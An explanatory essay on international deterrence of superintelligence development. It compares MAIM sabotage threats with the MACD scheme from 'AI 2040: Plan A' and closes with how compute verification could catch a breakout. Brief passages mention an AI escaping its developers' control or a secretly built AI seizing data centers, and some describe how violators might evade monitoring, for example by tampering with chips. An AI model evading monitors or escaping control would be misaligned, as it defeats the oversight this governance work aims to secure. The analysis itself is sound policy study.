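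The difference affects how sure a government must be before it acts. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that a rival's project is about to succeed. An attack brings the government a loss of *K* whether or not the project is close. It can prevent the loss *X* only if the project is close, and then it works with probability *f*. Attacking is better than doing nothing when *K* is less than *qfX*. The table uses the values of *X* from the earlier model and assumes that an attack works 90 percent of the time.

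| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed if an attack costs 60 | Confidence needed if an attack costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 8% |
| 15% | 35% | 6% |

At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a government would accept a loss of 60 to attack a project it thought was probably harmless. If sabotage carried only a small loss, the government would attack on much weaker evidence. A smaller loss makes the threat more believable but also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

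Waiting for better evidence may not help. Suppose the government is 50 percent sure today and its attack is 90 percent likely to work. By the time it is 90 percent sure, the rival may have protected its project well enough to cut the attack's chance of success to 40 percent. The product *qf* would fall from 0.45 to 0.36. At a 10 percent risk and a cost of 60, an attack is worthwhile only if *qf* is above 0.41, so the government would have reason to attack today but not later.

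In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's research with near paranoia and might easily misread it. They added that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack, which gives the threatening side another reason to hurry.

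Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and not from MAIM. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states toward early or mistaken attacks even if no one had proposed MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, an agreed escalation ladder and regular talks would make these impulses less dangerous.

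The strength of this reply depends on how likely states are to attack anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that writers disagree dramatically about how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a government that prepares for limited sabotage and explains its limits may prevent something worse. If preventive war is unlikely, the same preparations could create a new danger.

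Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, which was under way when they wrote in September 2025. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. The comparison shows that a strong state may sabotage a weaker one's program, but not that two nuclear powers could do this to each other and stay at peace.

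### Which projects would justify an attack?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, contrast the unmistakable launch of a nuclear missile with progress in AI, which comes in small steps. They ask when China would act if the United States moved gradually toward superintelligence, since no single improvement would seem a good reason to start a war.

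Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation without human help. But AI can take over research one task at a time, so a government may struggle to tell when people have stopped contributing. The MIRI essay also objects that this line comes very late. A company may let AI write most of its software for ordinary commercial reasons, and a decisive weapon could follow soon after. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would not solve the problem, because a model trained to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign intelligence service would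 have to judge all this from a distance.

The MIRI essay notes that some people think a recursion could move too fast for rivals to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to act. If it proved faster, they would use transparency measures to support an earlier line.

They also argue that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the US power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably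 be bolder if it knew that none would.

Both examples concern acts that a state can avoid. Russia can keep its aircraft at home, and a government can refrain from attacking the American grid. But AI companies move toward the feared threshold every time they improve a product, so a country cannot stay far from a vague threshold without giving up much of its AI industry. Vagueness may still discourage an extreme step, such as announcing a fully automated research program, but it gives a government little guidance about routine progress, where the threshold is hardest to see.

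Poor visibility makes the problem worse. Wildeford and Delaney think that developers may hide data centers or spread the work over many sites, and that a rival may misjudge how powerful an AI is even if the project is in the open. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat meant to obtain them. The state could instead threaten something it can see, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI, but this would amount to blackmail, and the threatened state would have reason to resist.

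Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and vague warnings, then add inspections as governments became worried enough to accept them. This breaks the circle if spies can see enough at the start. Their remark about lax security at AI companies suggests that spies can, but only while security stays lax.

The MIRI essay proposes a much earlier limit, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Outsiders can see factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and an attacker would have more time to act. But such a limit would stop the development of advanced AI entirely and delay some of its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope to leave ordinary AI services alone.

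### Delay or denial

The three RAND analysts also doubted that a believable threat of sabotage would be enough to deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their reason, which is that a state loses its AI program whether it halts the program itself or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are equal, the state may as well continue the program.

In the earlier model, a state got 40 for keeping the agreement and lost 60 if the other side stopped its breakout. Without an agreement, holding back may be worth nothing, because nobody has promised to hold back in return. If the state also loses only the project itself when it is sabotaged, then even a small chance of success makes racing worthwhile. Adding a loss of 60 improves deterrence, but at a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, deterrence still requires the state to expect at least a 75 percent chance of being stopped, compared with 58 percent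 under an agreement.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for good. The MIRI essay points out that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

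Destroying data centers has a similar weakness as long as the target can keep building. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and is on course to have 300 a year later. If an attack destroys 90 units, the country has 10 left, but if construction continues as planned, it will finish the year with 210, more than twice what it had before the attack. The government could also give all the surviving compute to its best developer. If that developer was using 20 units before the attack, it could have 10 almost at once. To prevent recovery, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly or cut off the supply of new chips, which could mean a much wider war.

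These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the MIRI essay argues that threatening to deny a rival its prize would be too weak a deterrent without a threat of punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Denial is usually less provocative, but a state that expects to dominate the world may accept a delay of a year or two. Deterring it would require a threat from the top of the escalation ladder.

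Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if others reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it refused all talks and hardened its data centers, everyone would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". These effects would help a government trying to gain time. But a rival that continues has not been deterred, and if those steps include force, the argument again relies on punishment.

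### Who deters the saboteur?

A government that attacks an American or Chinese data center should expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja had used American warnings of this kind as evidence that vague threats work. But if such warnings deter cyberattacks on the power grid, they may also deter attacks on data centers, and MAIM depends on China's willingness to carry those out.

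The RAND analysts called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a country with a good claim to self-defense can still face retaliation if its victim rejects the claim. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. A government that doesn't believe in it will see sabotage as an unprovoked attack on its companies.

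The number of targets is also in dispute. Mazarr writes that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that compute is still very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage. This centralization helps an attacker who wants to interrupt one leading project. Mazarr's figure is more relevant if the attacker wants to stop a large country from moving the work elsewhere, as most Amazon customers did after the strikes in the Gulf.

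### One estimate of the odds

In his December 2025 essay, Delaney gave MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working in practice. He assumed that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though he thought the logic would apply to other pairs of rivals. He divided the argument into three premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
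|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralize China's nuclear weapons |
| China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation |
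| The United States backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Development might continue at hardened or scattered sites |

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The three factors are one researcher's judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39 percent.

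Delaney gives several reasons why his first estimate is not higher. Influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough might surprise them. Even good spies might struggle to predict what an unprecedented technology will do. On the second premise, he notes that China might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, in which case it would not need to attack. On the third, he thinks American leaders would be more willing to compromise if China offered to restrain its own AI, but would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own.

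The estimate does not quite measure deterrence. Its second premise assumes that China has already attacked and caused a six-month delay. By Delaney's figures, that outcome has a 42 percent chance, whether or not the United States then gives in. If the threat worked perfectly, there would be no attack. Delaney recognizes this possibility when he says that the United States might do best not to race visibly if it expected an attack and expected to yield. Whether the resulting standoff would last for years is a separate question for him, and he thinks the answer would depend on verification.

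### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr would reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no country will suddenly be able to dominate the rest. The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep close watch on each other's progress and avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse, conceal and harden their AI infrastructure so that a first strike would achieve little. Two other RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

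This plan gives each country something like the survivable forces that stabilized the nuclear balance. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, neither side should urgently need to stop the other. But if he is wrong, resilience would protect a project that was about to dominate everyone or escape its developers' control, and rivals would have lost their best means of stopping it.

Patell and Guest study whether the United States could convince rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss such assurances because Russia would take no comfort from them. Patell and Guest agree that the task would be very hard if rivals were certain that America would gain overwhelming power. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today might not deter a country with that much power, and its leaders or their intentions might change. But rivals will probably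 be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it against them. If a rival put each probability at 50 percent, it would put the danger at 12.5 percent. Reassurance that halved only the last probability would halve the danger. But it would not help with a government that mainly fears developers will lose control of their AI.

### Staying easy to sabotage

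For MAIM to last, AI projects must remain easy to disrupt by means short of war. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that they won't. Large state-backed projects will probably have much better security than today's companies, and they may use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Even in recent wars, states with strong cyber forces have carried out few cyberattacks with very large effects. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missile strikes would remain as a threat. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous AI in a particular building would then have to choose between doing nothing and firing on the territory of a nuclear power.

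Technical progress could weaken even that threat. *Against racing to AGI* notes that better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given result, and that developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Large data centers might eventually become unnecessary for work beyond today's frontier. Deterrence could then slow AI progress for a while but not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

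They also point out that hardening takes time and money, which a country in a close race may not want to spare. But AI companies have reasons apart from MAIM to improve security, since a network open to foreign saboteurs is also open to thieves. Delaney writes that people who favor MAIM should want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and interrupt it without missiles, but few companies would choose to do this.

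One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralized even after they no longer had to, and not to harden it. If a state did this alone while its rival moved data centers underground, the state could not stop the rival's projects but would still be exposed to sabotage itself.

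## How would an agreement to make AI compute mutually destructible work?

MAIM assumes that rivals can already sabotage each other's data centers, whereas mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) would have them create that ability by treaty. The proposal comes from *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

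### The deal that MACD protects

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why each country might sign. The United States fears losing control of AI but cannot slow down alone without letting China overtake it. China has similar fears and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China will think it is losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. One of the scenario's authors conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thought the United States would then have more.

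Since neither government trusts the other, they start by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, finding the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Meanwhile the whole world stops training new models, according to a summary by the blogger hardlyworking1. Training later resumes under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

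Throughout, the deal slows software progress and lets hardware grow. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish what they find, and an international body called the Consortium bans any algorithm it considers too dangerous to use. Publication should also make the search less profitable, because competitors can copy the results. Romeo Dean, a co-author, agreed on the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

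The preference for hardware is partly about safety. A developer with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, while one short of compute may turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow. A government can also destroy chips, but it can't erase people's knowledge of an algorithm.

But Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a large stock of chips is dangerous if the deal fails. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If an explosion would have taken a year with the compute of 2030, the growth in compute allowed by the deal would shorten it as follows.

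| When the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | the same | a year |
| 2033 | about 100 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | less than a day |

The algorithms the Consortium has banned add to the danger, because a violator could start using all of them at once. MACD is meant to destroy the extra chips before a violator can do much with them.

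### American data centers in Mongolia

Under MACD, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and China puts its own in Canada. These nearby sites would be much easier to hit without nuclear weapons than the homeland sites Mazarr had in mind. China would also be attacking American property abroad rather than American soil, which should make a nuclear response less likely. The missiles would still land in a third country, whose government and voters might object.

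A country can keep its ability to destroy a rival's data centers only if the rival cannot defend them. A violator might jam its rival's forces and fly in troops to protect its own data centers, so Forethought suggests barring the United States from keeping any military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centers, and applying the same rule to others. Unlike the ABM Treaty, this would require both countries to build their most valuable industry in a place exposed to attack and keep their own soldiers away from it.

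Companies would also have to build power plants in Mongolia. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the country's whole grid can supply only about 2 gigawatts, a figure the reader got from an AI chatbot, and that training one recent model took about 1 gigawatt. An author replied that data centers on the scale they expect will need new power plants wherever they go, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia. New plants would answer the objection about capacity, but building anything in a remote, landlocked country is expensive.

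Two countries can each place their data centers within the other's reach, but this arrangement gets harder when other countries also own a lot of compute. In the scenario, countries other than the United States and China own 45 percent of the world's compute by 2040. Forethought asks where Europe's data centers would go. If some were near the United States and some near China, neither country could stop a European breakout without the other's help.

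### Continue messages

Each chip would stop working unless it kept receiving encrypted authorizations, called continue messages, from the other party. American chips in Mongolia would need these messages from China, and Chinese chips in Canada would need them from the United States. Either country could shut down the other's chips by no longer sending the messages. Unlike the switch that ASML is said to have, this method would still work if the chips' owner cut the cable, because the messages would stop arriving.

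If each message lasted 24 hours, a violator could keep computing for up to a day after the messages stopped. In 2033 that would be about 7 percent of a two-week intelligence explosion, but in 2040 it would be longer than the whole explosion. Messages that lasted an hour would leave a violator much less time, but any network failure longer than that would shut down every chip that depended on the link, even if nobody was at fault.

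A cutoff kills nobody, and the sender can reverse it by sending messages again. A government would therefore use it more readily than a missile and on weaker evidence, just as easy sabotage encouraged mistaken attacks under MAIM. A mistaken cutoff might mean a few days of lost computing, if the other side did not retaliate with something worse.

The weakness of a cutoff is that the violator holds the chips and may have secretly disabled the mechanism, so missiles serve as the backup. If, for illustration, a cutoff and a strike each had an 80 percent chance of stopping a violator and failed independently, at least one would work 96 percent of the time. In the earlier model, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, destruction was worthwhile for the betrayed side only if its chance of success exceeded 87 percent, a threshold that the two methods reach only in combination. Independence is an optimistic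 assumption, though, because a government planning a breakout would try to defeat both methods before it started.

### Factories, robots and what stays in storage

Sabotage is already less effective when the target can rebuild. In the scenario, rebuilding would be much faster, because by the mid-2030s AI-run robots can build chip plants, which can supply new data centers. So each country confines its chip plants and robots to special economic zones that the other can easily destroy.

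The zones also let everyone monitor AI-driven growth. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years, and America could crush its rival. Both countries therefore agree to keep AI-driven growth inside the zones, but this puts most of the new wealth in the target area. In the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, and Forethought concludes that fully carrying out MACD would destroy the vast majority of the physical economy. In the earlier model, the zones raise both the chance that destruction ends a breakout and the damage it does.

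Cold storage limits how much a country can lose. Each country keeps as much compute as it had before the deal, switched off and outside the reach of MACD. Without this reserve, a government that signed would risk ending up with less compute than if it had never signed, which would be a good reason to refuse. The reserve would soon be a small share of total compute. By Forethought's growth figures, the world's 2030 compute would equal about 1 percent of its total in 2033 and about 0.01 percent in 2040.

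The stored chips would still be enough to start an intelligence explosion, at roughly the old pace of a year, because the deal begins when the leading countries are on the brink of one. The world also would not be back exactly where it was in 2030, since everyone would by then have read a decade of published algorithms. The race therefore continues after destruction under MACD, but without the speed that the deal had added. Removing that added speed is what the AI Futures Project means by keeping progress reversible.

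### A violation from start to finish

Suppose in 2035 an American president decides to break out of the agreement. Engineers at some of the data centers in Mongolia load a banned algorithm and set millions of AIs to designing better ones, while the monitoring equipment shows ordinary work for customers. If nobody notices, the United States has gained a few days.

Chinese inspectors then find that the reports don't match what the machines are doing. Beijing has to decide whether this is a breakout, an equipment fault or a company cheating without its government's knowledge. Its mildest response is to stop sending continue messages and demand an explanation. The American chips run until their last authorization expires and then stop. Washington will probably then cut off the Chinese chips in Canada, or may already have done so, since it knew what was coming. If the explanation is convincing,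 both governments can start sending messages again, and each will have lost some days of computing.

If the American chips keep running after they should have stopped, China knows that someone has tampered with them, which is much stronger evidence of a breakout than the mismatched reports were. China fires at the data centers in Mongolia. The United States can expect to lose its own compute anyway, so it destroys the Chinese data centers in Canada to avoid falling behind. Each side must then decide whether to hit the other's chip plants and robots as well, since its rival could otherwise rebuild. If both do, they are left with their stored chips and whatever part of their economies lay outside the zones.

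The two sides could end up in a dispute even if nobody loads that algorithm, because they may disagree about the limits themselves. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 toward AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban in both countries. The critical essay objects that two countries able to cripple each other's economies will want to know how they will settle such disputes before either moves to use that power. In reply, the authors said they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. They added that transparency and MACD would improve on the present even if governments otherwise had to "muddle through".

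That reply is reasonable for a scenario, but a treaty would need a clearer trigger. Schelling advised tying a threat to acts that everyone can see, and "an algorithm that most countries consider unsafe" is not such an act. Tampering with the continue messages or moving chips out of the agreed sites comes closer. MACD's triggers would be clearer for violations of its own rules than for the research it exists to restrain.

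### Sabotage by consent

Dan Hendrycks complained in a comment on the announcement that the scenario devoted a whole section to MACD without mentioning MAIM, which he called the "generalization" of MACD. He said he had told the group so before publication. The group apologized for the oversight and promised a footnote. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likewise calls MACD a version of MAIM.

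MACD resembles MAIM in that the joint off-switches Hendrycks and colleagues recommended serve much the same purpose as continue messages. The difference is that under MACD both sides agree in advance to be vulnerable. A country that buries its data centers under MAIM is taking a sensible precaution, and its rivals can only watch their threat weaken. Under MACD, digging would itself be a breach, and the other side could respond while the data centers were still exposed. A country that had signed a treaty providing for strikes would also find it harder to call a strike against it unprovoked.

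Consent also lets the victim retaliate well short of nuclear war, since the attacker's data centers are equally exposed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomes this symmetry. Each of a few powers could set off a "global compute winter", but none could shut down its enemies' AI while sparing its own, which makes MACD hard to use to dominate others. A government that punishes a violation must therefore expect to lose its own compute.

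These advantages require time and cooperation. A state with the means could threaten sabotage tomorrow, but MACD requires two rivals to redesign their chips, move their data centers abroad and admit each other's inspectors. Until they finish, they have only whatever deterrence MAIM provides.

### Keeping compute scarce

MACD is needed on this scale only because the deal lets compute grow. Under a draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would instead cap the size of training runs, track chips to verify compliance, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence until people could build it safely. Its drafters accept that verification might leak secrets and that the limits would be costly for industry and financial markets. With training capped, a violator would start from a much smaller base than in Plan A, so the others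 would have more time to respond and less need for missiles aimed at data centers.

Forethought leans the same way, though without much confidence. It would freeze hardware first and let software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later if that turns out to be safer, but will be very reluctant to destroy chips they have already built. The drawback is that a secret project could steal the new algorithms more easily than it could steal a giant data center.

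Nate Soares of MIRI doubts Plan A would work as written but calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development altogether. The AI Futures Project lists a shutdown as an alternative but does not recommend it, mainly because it expects any shutdown agreement to break down eventually, leaving nothing to slow the race that follows.

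One reader of the announcement thought governments could solve this by dismantling the chip supply chain. They would destroy many existing AI chips, the plants that make them, the EUV machines in those plants and the equipment for building more such machines, and disperse the engineers. Because the destruction would come first, the plan would not rely on a threat that others might doubt. The reader estimated that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding everything and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement.

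One author agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret stock of 100,000 might be decisive if there were hardly any data centers, though it would matter little if there were many. The reader answered that spies would probably find such a project, and thought Plan A was more vulnerable to cheating because a secretly built AI could seize some of the legal data centers and an existing robot economy. The estimate of 10 to 20 years is also uncertain. Another reader cited reports that Chinese engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in 2025 and that Beijing wants it to produce working chips by 2028.

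### Where governments stand

In the scenario, the deal follows a 2028 American presidential election that is mostly about AI. Actual talks are at a much earlier stage. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both governments said they would continue to cooperate on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center saw "significant practical constraints" on deeper cooperation, especially where AI touches nuclear weapons, and expected mutual transparency about strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term. On May 19, 2026, after another summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a government-level AI dialogue, according to MEXC's *U.S. and China agreed to start a government-level AI dialogue* (2026).

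In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November, and neither government appears to have published any results from the dialogue. An incident channel would be useful under MACD, because a government that had just stopped sending continue messages would urgently need to hear the other side's explanation. But no government appears to have publicly discussed making its compute destructible by a rival, or even moving its data centers to where a rival could reach them.

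## Could a violation be detected and stopped in time?

Suppose two governments have placed their data centers within each other's reach. The threat to destroy them deters a breakout only if the destruction can come soon enough to matter. The betrayed side has to detect the violation, decide what to do and destroy the compute, all before the violator's lead becomes irreversible:

*T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(destroy) < *T*(irreversible).

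The deadline for stopping a violation may fall well before anyone has built superintelligence. Partway through an intelligence explosion, the violator might already have an AI that can disrupt its rival's forces, or have had enough time to copy its new AI to a safe place. A missile takes only minutes to strike, and cutting off continue messages takes perhaps hours to work, so detecting the violation and deciding how to respond would probably take up most of the available time.

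### How fast could a breakout be?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's July 2026 critique of Plan A, calculated how this deadline shrinks as compute grows. He used growth rates from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the world's compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 add 2.1 orders of magnitude, or a little over 100-fold growth. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add 1.9, or nearly another 100-fold.

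The AI Futures Project estimates a fivefold speedup from each tenfold increase. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks by 2033 (25 times as fast) and 14 hours by 2040 (625 times as fast). The one-year starting figure is only an illustration.

The result depends heavily on the fivefold estimate.

| Speedup from each tenfold increase in compute | Length of explosion in 2033 | Length of explosion in 2040 |
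|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |

If the speedup were only twofold, the betrayed side would have about three weeks in 2040, long enough to investigate and hear the other government's explanation. The growth rates matter less than the speedup. With the fivefold speedup, an explosion in 2040 would last about a day and a half at the low end of the range of growth rates for the late 2030s, and about five hours at the high end.

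Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the fivefold figure is a judgment, and extending it over four tenfold increases is questionable. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't help when one experiment has to wait for the result of another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a looser estimate in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. But Davidson also raises the possibility that a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether in 2030. The extra chips would then be more dangerous, because the deal would have made an explosion possible.

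These deadlines determine how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose monitors have a 10 percent chance each day of noticing a breakout, and that deciding and destroying together take one day. If a breakout in 2033 becomes irreversible after 15 days, the monitors have 14 days to notice it and a 77 percent chance of doing so (1 − 0.9^14). If it becomes irreversible halfway through, they have about six days and a 47 percent chance. In the earlier model of a destruction pact, deterrence required a detection rate of about 64 percent at a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and about 32 percent at a 10 percent risk. The monitors would meet the lower requirement in both cases, but the higher one only if they had the full 14 days. If an explosion took 14 hours, as in the fivefold case for 2040, monitoring could not help, because deciding and destroying would alone take a day.

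### Finding the chips

The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs, and groups them by how much cooperation they need. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and others need rules about the chips.

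Satellites can photograph a site without permission, and a data center that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centers from satellite images and public records, estimated that its map covered about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide as of November 2025. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but a treaty that relied on finding data centers would leave a lot of doubt about compliance.

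Tracking the chips is more promising. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, can manufacture them. Inspectors at the factories could make sure that new chips go only to licensed data centers. Most existing chips are in giant data centers, and the two governments could trace the rest through their makers' sales records. The estimate that 98.5 percent of existing chips would end up in audited sites is based on this method.

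Smuggling makes the records less useful. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even China's government may not know where smuggled American chips have gone. China might then want a deal but be unable to prove that it had declared everything, and American officials would suspect a secret project. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

A chip could also prove its location, for example by exchanging signals with servers in known places. That would spare inspectors some visits, but only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Current chips probably need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on this method.

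### Checking what the chips are doing

Under Plan A, companies would publish what happens in their research data centers but keep the data centers that serve customers private. Kokotajlo prefers continuous public logs to auditors who visit once a month, because a company could start forbidden work as soon as the auditors left. Davidson calculates that in 2033 the company could finish an intelligence explosion about two weeks before they came back. Experts at rival companies might also recognize dangerous work that a few government auditors would miss. But someone would still have to check that the logs match what the chips did and that the private data centers are not secretly training new models.

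*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its assumptions about technology and politics are deliberately pessimistic. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need large investments. In one proposed scheme, governments would install single-purpose verification devices in data centers and build another data center that both sides had verified.

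*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a newer design hosted on MIRI's website, describes how such a system might work. Devices on the network cables record the data going into and out of the chips. The operator commits to these records in advance, so it cannot change them later. Inspectors then check a random sample of the records on machines with no outside connection, to keep company secrets from leaking.

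Random sampling makes this practical. If one record in a thousand comes from forbidden work, a check of 300 random records has a 26 percent chance of including at least one, and a check of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. An intelligence explosion would need a great deal of computing, so its share of the records should be much larger than one in a thousand, unless the violator can keep the work out of the records. In an online discussion of the design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant suggests sampling the cables as well, so that the operator never knows which ones the inspectors are watching.

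The same participant advises starting with checks on inference (running finished models) because methods for verifying training are not ready. Until they are, inspectors would audit models after training, which could be too late to stop a fast breakout. The design keeps zero-knowledge proofs in reserve until they mature. These would let an operator prove mathematically that it had followed the rules without revealing its data, but the AI Futures Project considers them too expensive at present.

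The developers are optimistic. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people in the field have mostly agreed on a first version. It would combine devices that operators can add to existing data centers with a separate group of verification computers that have strict limits on outgoing data. Neither government would have to trust the other's chips. The technical details had not been published when he wrote.

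In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, lists network taps, power monitors and proof that a machine has erased its memory among the technologies that some verification schemes will need. It also asks governments and companies which claims they most want to verify. In Amodo's first erasure test, wiping one rack of servers took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped.

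Alexander, who has recommended grants to organizations in this field, says the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the equipment would cost less than $10 billion initially and later add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Money therefore seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. It will be harder to show that the equipment works against a state trying to defeat it, and no two rival governments appear to have used such a system on each other yet.

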